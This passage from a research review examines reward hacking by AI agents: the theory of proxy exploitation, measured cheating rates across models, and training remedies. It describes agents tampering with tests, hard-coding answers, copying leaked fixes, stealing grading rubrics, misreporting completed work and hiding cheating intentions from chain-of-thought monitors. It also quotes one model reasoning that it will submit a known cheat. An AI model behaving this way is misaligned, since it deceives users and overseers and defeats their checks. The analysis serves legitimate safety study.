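Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This counts against a simple rule that more capable models exploit a proxy more, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and that the curves may not hold for models that can. OpenAI's agents, which set out to fool a scorer, are such models.

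### Why the true reward falls instead of levelling off

Random error in a proxy does not by itself explain the decline. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The expected true value is then the proxy score multiplied by the true value's share of the total variance, which here is one half. An answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true value of 2, and the other 2 points are expected error. Each extra point of proxy score still adds half a point of expected true value, so more optimisation never lowers it. Gao and colleagues use this calculation to argue that something else must cause the fall they observed, which they mainly attribute to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. On such answers, a feature like length can continue to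 raise the reward long after it has stopped improving the answer.

Scarce data can also limit the benefit of optimisation without reversing it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a ceiling on the gain available from *M* comparisons between answers and a KL divergence of at most *K*:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the spread of true reward among answers, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If *p* is 1, the data limit is about 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third. Optimising past the point where *K* equals the logarithm cannot raise this limit, but it need not do harm. Aouad and colleagues show that gains of this order are achievable by using the best possible estimate from the data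 as the proxy. The expected score of such a proxy equals the expected true reward, so further optimisation can only help or make no difference.

They also ran experiments in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences. The best achievable reward grew very slowly with data, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, though, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the results support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

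The result is different when the error has heavier tails than the true value, so that extreme errors are much more common than extremely good answers. Suppose a proxy is accurate except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scorer. The fault adds a bonus of at least 100 points, and a bonus ten times as large is only ten times as rare. True value again follows the standard normal distribution and is independent of the fault. The highest-scoring of 100 answers usually avoids the fault, and its true value averages about 2.3. Among 10,000 answers, about ten trigger the fault, and the one with the largest bonus nearly always scores highest. Its true value averages about zero, no better than an answer picked at random. If answers that trigger the fault also tend to be bad, optimisation leaves the user worse off than no optimisation.

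*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that training with a penalty for drifting from the original model (a KL penalty) can still end in reward hacking when the error in the reward scores is heavy-tailed, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The penalty depends on how unlikely the new outputs were under the original model, not on how wrong their scores are.

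Real proxies have to be checked for such errors case by case. A test suite with only pass or fail results cannot produce enormous rewards, so what matters is how often cheating passes compared with honest work. If 20% of attempts pass honestly and 1% pass by cheating, about one rewarded attempt in 21 is a cheat. On a harder task where only 0.1% pass honestly and 1% still pass by cheating, ten in eleven are. On an impossible task, every rewarded attempt is a cheat, which is one reason the faulty tasks in OpenAI's training matter.

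Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which covers best-of-*n* and similar methods that select among a model's answers after training. Under the theorem, as selection becomes stricter, the true reward follows one of four patterns: it rises throughout, falls throughout, falls and then rises, or rises and then falls. Only the last pattern is reward hacking, so the theorem is weaker than its title suggests.

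Even this needs a further condition on how true value varies with the proxy. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward of the answer with the highest proxy score is then about 0.61 with 3 samples, 0.05 with 50 and 0.99 with 5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again as the number of samples grows.

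### The argument from economics

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a similar problem in employment. A worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure some better than others. Rewarding the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a school that pays teachers by test results may get more drilling and less discussion. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI and concludes that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

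Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among *N* qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each. The developer's evaluation measures only *K* < *N* of them. If a quality has true importance *w* and weight *r* in the evaluation, the agent acts as if its importance were λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* when it is measured and (1 − λ)*w* when it is not. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aim, governs the agent's behaviour.

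The agent divides its effort so that an extra unit would bring the same return on every quality. It always gives unmeasured qualities the least weight relative to their true importance, so they receive less effort than the developer would want, and the total value of the work falls. Suppose correctness and readability matter equally, the evaluation covers only correctness, and quality is the square root of effort. With *r* = *w* = 1 and λ = ½, the agent puts 80% of its effort into correctness instead of 50%, and the work loses 5.1% of its possible value.

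One important assumption in Wang and Huang's argument is easy to question, although they present their assumptions as ones that no alignment researcher should deny. They treat any evaluation that produces fewer numbers than there are qualities as incomplete. A single score equal to the true objective would count as incomplete, yet an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the developer wanted. The argument works only if the evaluation leaves some qualities out or weights them wrongly. Most real evaluations probably do, but this does not follow from their being finite.

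The fixed budget also matters. If work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, as careful reasoning might improve both correctness and clarity, the loss shrinks. Wang and Huang acknowledge this but argue that some loss remains as long as the link between the two is imperfect.

The paper's most striking claim is that adding tools makes the problem worse without limit. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, whether the agent used it properly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool could cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. The share covered tends towards zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

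This warning about coverage is plausible, but lower coverage does not necessarily mean greater harm. Wang and Huang assume that distortion rises as coverage falls, and their earlier result does not establish this. The outcome depends on how much weight the evaluation gives to what it measures. The table extends the example above to more qualities, all equally important, while the evaluation still covers only one.

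| Number of qualities | Value lost if the measured quality keeps a weight of 1 | Value lost if its weight equals the number of qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 80.3% |

In the middle column the loss shrinks, because one favoured quality among a hundred receives little of the total effort. In the right-hand column, where the evaluation treats the measured quality as if it were the whole job, the loss grows, as Wang and Huang predict. Their assumptions allow both results. They propose a fair test, which is to give the same model more tools and check whether quality falls where nobody measures it, but they report no such experiment.

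Skalse and colleagues describe an earlier, harsher result from 2020, when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that optimising a proxy that omits some of what matters can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. That proof also needs particular conditions, including diminishing returns and rising costs.

The economic model fits neglect better than sabotage. Its agent skimps on unmeasured work but leaves the evaluation alone, whereas OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the scorer and falsify records. Wang and Huang also consider agents that weaken their own evaluation, and suggest that doing so becomes advantageous to the agent above some level of capability. They call this a conjecture because the proof is incomplete.

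### From an exploitable gap to a model that cheats

Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition treats all policies alike, whether or not training is likely to reach them. For example, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would score worse on a dishwashing proxy than a robot that washed them, but much better on what people want. That makes the proxy hackable, even though this pair of policies is no cause for concern. In experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately built imperfect proxies for several simulated environments, and optimising those proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

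The policy that scores highest on a hackable proxy can still be the best one. Suppose the three rooms are each worth 1, but the proxy gives 3 points for A and 1 each for B and C. The proxy is hackable because it wrongly ranks cleaning only A above cleaning B and C. Yet a robot with time for every room gets its highest proxy score by cleaning all three, as the owner wants. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) makes the related point that correcting the reward for a few steps may be enough to recover the best behaviour. The corrected proxy could still be hackable by the strict definition.

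Some recent theory addresses likelihood more directly. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy in which an agent that optimises over a very large space of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability. This is a much stronger result than the existence of a gap, but it holds for a particular way of selecting outcomes. Applying it to a language model requires showing that training resembles that selection. Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026) examines how much communication people and AI systems need before they agree on many objectives. Nayebi also argues that with many possible tasks and limited samples, evaluation will miss rare but serious cases. This is a good reason to expect gaps to persist, though training that uses equally limited samples may miss the same cases.

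*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* analyzes how large a failure can be in a related problem, in which an agent plans using an inaccurate model of its surroundings. Such an agent may prefer the worse of two policies. Suppose the model's predictions of what happens next are off by at most 1% and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. When the agent plans about 10 steps ahead, the amount by which the model favors the worse policy and the amount by which that policy is actually worse cannot both exceed about 0.8, out of a possible total of 10. At 100 steps, the limit is about 50 out of 100. Small errors can therefore matter much more in long tasks, although these figures are worst cases and a typical error may have a much smaller effect.

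The theorems establish that when a system can vary its behaviour freely, any informative proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward leaves some exploitable gap. This supports calling reward hacking structural in principle. The theorems do not establish how large the gap is, how much harm it would do or whether training will produce a policy that exploits it. A developer can claim that a particular model will not cheat on a particular task without contradicting them, but must support the claim with evidence about that model and task.

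## How often do leading models cheat, and is the rate falling?

In tests on particular tasks, leading models have cheated at rates from zero to 95%. The rate can also vary widely for a single model. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of impossible programming problems, but on 1% after the researchers changed a few sentences of its instructions.

### The UK government's tests

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which compares five recent models on hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent looks for a hidden flag and must stay within set limits. AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules in order to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A language model read the full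 record of each run and marked any attempt to cheat. It can miss some attempts, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

AISI shows the rates in a chart. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives them as percentages, with 475 runs per model. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Model | Developer | Runs with a detected attempt | Rate |
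|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 37 | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be. AISI saw no clear trend in cheating with capability and infers that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a modest trend, though they are evidence against a steep one.

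AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not reliably admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often called the action permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. Their chains of thought often did not mention the cheating either. Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write and rarely wrote any for the step in question, so the omission doesn't prove concealment. But in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

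These rates count attempts to cheat. As far as AISI knows, no model has cheated undetected in the capability results AISI publishes. A study that counted only successful cheats could have reported a rate near zero for the same behaviour.

### Tasks with no honest solution

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written descriptions, then told models to follow the descriptions. A model can pass only by cheating, so its pass rate shows how often it cheats successfully. On problems drawn from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected answer was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained puzzles where one expected answer was wrong, it passed only 2.9%.

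Those figures come from the strictest instructions, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The drop from 92% to 1% came from switching from loose to strict wording on puzzles with contradictory tests. The same change cut the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, from above 85% to 33%. On the software projects with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues also let models end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's rate then fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

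Explicit rules have done less in other studies. Rogero reproduces results from METR's 2025 tests in which the original prompt led to reward hacking in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when it asked for only the methods the designer likely intended. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents cheated in 57.1% of runs on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. One plausible reason for the difference is that Zhong and colleagues gave their models an acceptable way to stop without a passing result, whereas METR's wording only ruled out cheating and the model still had to earn a score.

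Agents also cheat more on tasks that are faulty by accident. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard puzzles and left the test files editable. Nine of the puzzles were ambiguous, for instance because the scorer accepted only one of several correct answers. On the 145 clear puzzles, the agents hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests in 5 of 435 attempts, about 1%. On the ambiguous ones, they did so in 9 of 27 attempts, a third. Such flaws are common. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used test built from real software bugs, are broken.

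Difficulty has a similar effect even when an honest solution exists. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on jobs such as data processing and log analysis, giving each model 40 task instances and 35 longer chains of tasks. On the standard versions, cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then lengthened the typical honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23 and left the same shortcuts in place. All 13 models cheated more, with Sonnet 4.5 rising to 1.8% and R1-Zero to 22.3%. Sonnet 4.5's increase is too small to be statistically significant on its own, but the increase across all 13 models is stronger evidence of an effect.

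Closing the shortcuts had a larger effect than making the tasks longer. Thaman hid files that held answers, protected the scoring code and checked each step, and the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no change in the share of tasks solved. The rate therefore depends on the environment as well as the model, and a low rate may be due mostly to the environment.

### Cheating when the model could have done the work

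An audit at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, suggests that models also cheat when they aren't stuck. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The agent judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history.

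Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks. If 63% of those passes relied on a retrieved fix, those passes make up about 55 points of the score. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell by 14 points, to 73.0%, so the model could apparently have written its own fix on most of the tasks where it copied one.

Looking up a project's own fix for a bug is cheating only if we accept an implied rule that the model must fix the bug itself, which is what the score is supposed to measure. A programmer who looked up the fix at work would be doing the job well. AISI instead counted actions that went beyond a defined scope or broke a stated rule, which is one reason its rates are so much lower.

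METR found more plainly illicit behaviour in early 2026. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a coding test called MirrorCode, and tried elaborate ways of stealing the grading rubric from the testing software.

### Bad work that passes its tests

Some studies count poor work as well as rule-breaking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 programming tasks that range in size from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent sees tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the written specification requires. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. An agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones has a gap of 43 points. Claude Code's average gaps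 were between 43 and 48 points.

Every model did well on the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps. The gaps grew with code size. The 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests.

That compiler is a cheat, but an agent that writes its features honestly can also have a large gap if those features fail in combination. Weaker models make more such mistakes, so the finding that cheating declines with capability may partly reflect rising competence. It does not really contradict Zhong and colleagues, who found that more capable models generally cheat more on the altered software projects.

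Gabor and colleagues faced a similar choice about solutions that handle the test cases with a rough rule but fail in general, and they put these in a separate category. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded answers on 2.1% of the clear puzzles and wrote rough-rule solutions on another 20.7%, so its cheating rate is about 2% or 23%, depending on whether rough-rule solutions count.

### Ordinary use

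Tests are artificial, and real users rarely leave an answer key where a model can find it. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examines 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model searched them for cases where the agent weakened tests or review without permission, or told the user that work was more complete or better checked than it was. A second model challenged every case that the first rated severe, meaning flagrant or seriously harmful.

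Severe weakening of oversight occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 public SWE-chat sessions, and severe overstatement in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% of 3,671 and 0.1% of 3,627. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that one SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened oversight, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules to break. Many other sessions had no review to evade, so the rate among sessions with review is probably higher than 1.9%.

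A 2% rate of severe misconduct in real projects may matter more than a 50% rate of looking up answers in a test. Most of the other studies record only whether a run involved cheating, not how much damage it did. In one AISI test that a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. A cheating rate would count that run, or the run of an agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face, the same as one in which a model searched the web for a solution.

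### Trends from one model to the next

The evidence shows no single trend. Gabor and colleagues found no significant change in cheating over time across all the models they tested, but they did find a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models improved less.

By contrast, Jain's figures show later Claude models gaining more from leaked answers. On a second test, SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor compared scores with and without access to those answers. At the highest effort setting, access raised Opus 4.6's score by 0.3 points, Opus 4.7's by 4.3 and Opus 4.8's by 9.1. It raised GPT-5.4's score by 3.8 points and GPT-5.5's by 3.4. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on its main suite of software tasks. It cheated so often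 that METR did not treat the results as a robust measure of the model's ability.

The studies of Claude can all be right because they did not all record the same kind of cheating. Gabor and colleagues mainly recorded models tampering with tests and hard-coding answers, while Cursor recorded models finding answers elsewhere. Developers may have trained away the first kind while models got better at the second. Gabor and colleagues add that a fixed set of puzzles gets easier for each new model, so they cannot rule out that cheating has moved to harder tasks instead of declining.

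Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, shows the largest recent drop in cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested it in environments built to tempt models into cheating. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the model with the next lowest rate.

Part of this drop may come from recognising tests. In one environment, peralice added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable scorer, and peralice tentatively thinks that, outside obvious traps, it overclaims and exploits weak scorers about as much as Opus 5.5. The size of the added line's effect is uncertain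 because peralice tried it in only one environment and the work took a couple of days.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one underlying model with different safeguards. For the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, investigators examined the model's internal activity during behavioural tests. They judged that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the test records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can convert a 10% cheating rate in tests into a rate in use.

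The newest OpenAI and Google models with rates above are GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those rates don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models cheat less than their predecessors.

The number of incidents can rise even if the rate of cheating really falls. If agents cheat in 10% of 1,000 runs, there are 100 incidents. If the rate falls to 2% while use grows to 100,000 runs, there are 2,000. To keep the total at 100, the rate would have to fall to 0.1%. A developer that reports only the rate shows how reliable a single run is, but the harm to everyone else depends on the number of incidents and how bad each one is.

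### Cheating across developers

AISI's statement that every model it tested attempted to cheat could be true even if each model cheated rarely. A model that cheated in only 1% of runs would have a better than 99% chance of being caught at least once in 475 independent runs. The range of models in which cheating has been found is more informative. Researchers have recorded it in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and smaller developers have found it in their own. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin at the AI company Poolside, reports that a model in training gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend by exploiting project history left in the test files. When Cursor blocked access to the answers, the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, a larger drop than Opus 4.8's.

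One company's mistake cannot explain cheating by models from several developers. But these developers train in similar ways, often with the same kinds of automatically scored tasks, so their shared methods could explain the pattern as easily as something inherent in proxies. Rates also vary between closely related models. Thaman measured 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples. That makes training the likely source of the gap, although the two procedures also differed in other ways.

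## Can training remove reward hacking, or does it move or hide it?

Training can remove particular cheats, and in small experiments it has removed nearly all the cheating that researchers could detect. Nobody has yet shown that it removed the tendency to cheat from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Some remedies led models to cheat in another way, or to keep cheating without writing about it.

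### How one rewarded cheat becomes a habit

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm, has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less probable. Suppose a model attempts a hard programming task eight times. Seven attempts fail honestly and score 0, while one tampers with the tests and scores 1. The average is 1/8, so the cheat scores 7/8 above it and each honest failure scores 1/8 below. The update makes the cheat more probable and all seven honest approaches less probable, even if one of them was nearly right.

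A model that cheats in 1% of attempts will cheat at least once in only about 8% of such groups, and the other groups contain no cheating to reinforce. But each reinforced cheat makes further cheating more likely. If every round of training raised the odds of cheating by 10%, the rate would climb from 1% to 10% in about 25 rounds and reach 50% after another 23.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed this process while training an open 14-billion-parameter model on programming-contest problems. The tests that set the reward had three known weaknesses, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. A complete set of tests, not used for the reward, showed which solutions were correct. The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete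 tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of solutions were cheats, meaning they passed at least 80% of the flawed tests and under 10% of the complete ones.

Throughout training, the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the replies. The model passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness around step 27, for predicting test results around step 47, and for explaining how a bad solution could pass around step 103. The paper calls these abilities together PRIME. Sustained cheating, in at least a quarter of solutions, began only around step 164.

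Occasional cheats appeared well before step 164. In an example from step 40, the model used the always-equal object and apparently took it for a proper solution. By step 140, it wrote that the same trick did not solve the problem, and added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." The model defended 82% of the fixed set of cheats as correct at step 40, but only 14% at step 200. Most likely, the model found a cheat by accident, and training then reinforced both the cheat and the model's understanding of why it worked.

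Knowledge of what a test misses predicted misconduct here, though it is not misconduct itself and a good code reviewer needs it too. Some checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) cheated in under 5% of solutions but scored high on the researchers' questions about exploits, and twenty steps later the cheating rate was 37%. The chain of thought gave less warning because it omitted about a third of the understanding of exploits that the model showed when asked directly. Exactly how early the warning came depends on where the researchers set their thresholds. They had also planted the weaknesses themselves, and an unknown flaw would be harder to ask about.

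### From a cheat to a preference for the grader

A model could learn to do whatever the grader (the automatic process that scores it) will reward, which is more general than learning a set of tricks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. It is hard to observe because a model trying to satisfy the grader acts the same as one trying to satisfy the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

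The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. They took checkpoints from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

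The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The documents may explain little of the 87%, since the late checkpoint had broken the promise at about that rate before it saw any. The 9% is more informative, because the model became honest once it believed that honesty would be rewarded. On 14 coding tests, the checkpoints also became more inclined to follow the grader over users or developers on minor style choices, such as quotation marks. But the trend varied from test to test, and the two checkpoints barely differed on a simpler measure, how often they reasoned openly about the grader (30 to 32% of transcripts). None of these results describe the o3 that OpenAI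 released, which had safety training.

Rewarding cheating seems to strengthen the preference. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The pattern also extends beyond code. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by unintended actions, five of them unrelated to programming. They found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of exploitation.

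Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, trained models on harmless money tasks while showing them a running balance. The models then pursued displayed payoffs in unfamiliar kinds of task. When a dashboard showed a payoff for an unsafe action, they abandoned a safe action that they otherwise always took, and they returned to it when the researchers hid the dashboard. Models trained without seeing the balance stayed honest. The environment was artificial, but the comparison separates the effect of a visible score from the effect of the tasks.

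Training a model on a narrow kind of misconduct can also produce much broader misconduct, called emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that learning to cheat on coding tasks can have a similar effect, including sabotage during unrelated tasks. Beigi and colleagues found that their model's understanding of exploits accounted for 77% of the variation between checkpoints in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Both rose during training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that one caused the other, though the understanding rose about 45 steps earlier.

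### Repairing the tasks

The most direct remedy is to stop the cheat from earning a reward. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Qwen model, during reinforcement learning on software tasks, tended to earn rewards by looking up the project's later fixes. Xiaomi removed the leak from its own training environments and reports that repeated checks found no reward hacking in its model. There is usually more than one leak, however. *Maco-RL* also describes models recovering finished code from build files, installed copies of the project and parallel folders, all of which its developers removed. Gui catalogued at least seven ways agents searched a project's stored or online history for the answer.

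Closing only some of the weaknesses in a model's tests can shift its cheating to those that remain. Beigi and colleagues copied their model at about step 180 of training, when it was cheating in 40% of its solutions, and continued training each copy under a different reward. Some copies faced tests with two of the three weaknesses closed. Within 60 steps, these copies were using the remaining weakness in 49 to 61% of their solutions, and it accounted for 85 to 91% of their cheats. Questioning the copies revealed the change of target 12 to 17 steps before their behaviour changed.

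The researchers trained another copy of the model on the complete tests, which had no known weaknesses. Its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its understanding of the old weaknesses hardly changed. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, cheating passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Repairing the tests had stopped most of the cheating without removing the understanding the model needed to resume it. That understanding faded only under random rewards, which cannot teach a model to program.

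Beigi and colleagues also suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with this understanding. The cheating rate fell by 26 percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. But the model failed more tasks outright, and the researchers do not consider the method a clean fix.

It may therefore matter whether a repair comes before or after the habit forms. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a training environment that intercepted every attempt to fetch a published solution and returned a warning. When the developers lifted the block after training, the finished model scored slightly lower. They attribute the drop to the model cheating badly because it had never practised. This is encouraging, but the model still tried to cheat, so the block seems to have limited its skill at cheating more than its inclination to cheat.

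Repairing the training tasks has had the best results of any remedy, and it nearly eliminated reward hacking in the controlled runs described earlier. But it is hard to repair every flawed task, since OpenAI admits that it cannot easily check them all at the scale of its training. None of these reports compares two otherwise identical frontier models, one trained on repaired tasks and the other on the originals.

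### Penalising the cheats that get caught

Developers who cannot repair every task can instead deduct reward whenever a monitor catches the model cheating. Some people argue that this makes perfect environments unnecessary. Police do not catch every thief, and theft can still be a bad bet. Suppose an undetected cheat earns 1, a detected one costs 2, and *q* is the chance of detection. The average result is

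(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 1 − 3*q*

which is negative once *q* exceeds one third. If honest work would earn 1 half the time, cheating has to beat an average of 0.5, and a detection rate above one sixth is enough to make honesty the better choice. The full third is necessary only when honest work earns nothing. Deterrence is thus hardest on impossible tasks, where models also cheat most.

The calculation is sound for a single kind of cheat with a fixed chance of detection. Suppose that 95% of a model's cheats are crude, with an 80% chance of detection, and 5% are subtle, with a 10% chance. The monitor catches 76.5% overall, more than twice the rate that deterrence seemed to require. But a crude cheat loses 1.4 on average and a subtle one gains 0.7, so training suppresses crude cheats and reinforces subtle ones. As subtle cheats take over, the overall detection rate falls towards 10%. A monitor that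 keeps changing, with surprise inspections of tasks where models have cheated before, would do better, but its operators would still need another way to discover the cheats it missed.

Penalties can also teach a model to hide its cheating. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that lost reward for revealing an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave such intentions out of its reasoning and kept cheating.

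Penalizing only the final answer may still make a model's reasoning less revealing. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* shows that this can happen in a task where a model works out whether an object will set off a detector. The output is penalized either for each use of a given word or through a judge's grade. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned in the answer can spread to the reasoning.

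However, a model that doesn't mention a shortcut isn't necessarily hiding it. According to *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, models often misreport their work after reasoning no more elaborate than "Let me summarize what I've done." Across many models, cheating is also correlated with inventing plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that does not exist. Some unmentioned shortcuts may therefore come from general carelessness about truth. A monitor that reads the chain of thought will miss these shortcuts whether the model is hiding them or being careless.

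The deterrence argument also depends on how the model decides whether to cheat. If the model weighs its chances of detection, it has a reason to cheat wherever checks are weaker than they were in training, as they often are in ordinary use. The late o3 checkpoint is a worrying example because its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. If the model instead repeats what earned reward, the penalties may have little effect in situations unlike those in training. Deterrence therefore needs either comparable checks after release or some other training that makes the model honest when nobody checks.

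It also assumes that the model cannot change *q*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a strict second check, so they tried to tamper with the scoring. An agent with enough access could also tamper with a monitor.

### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

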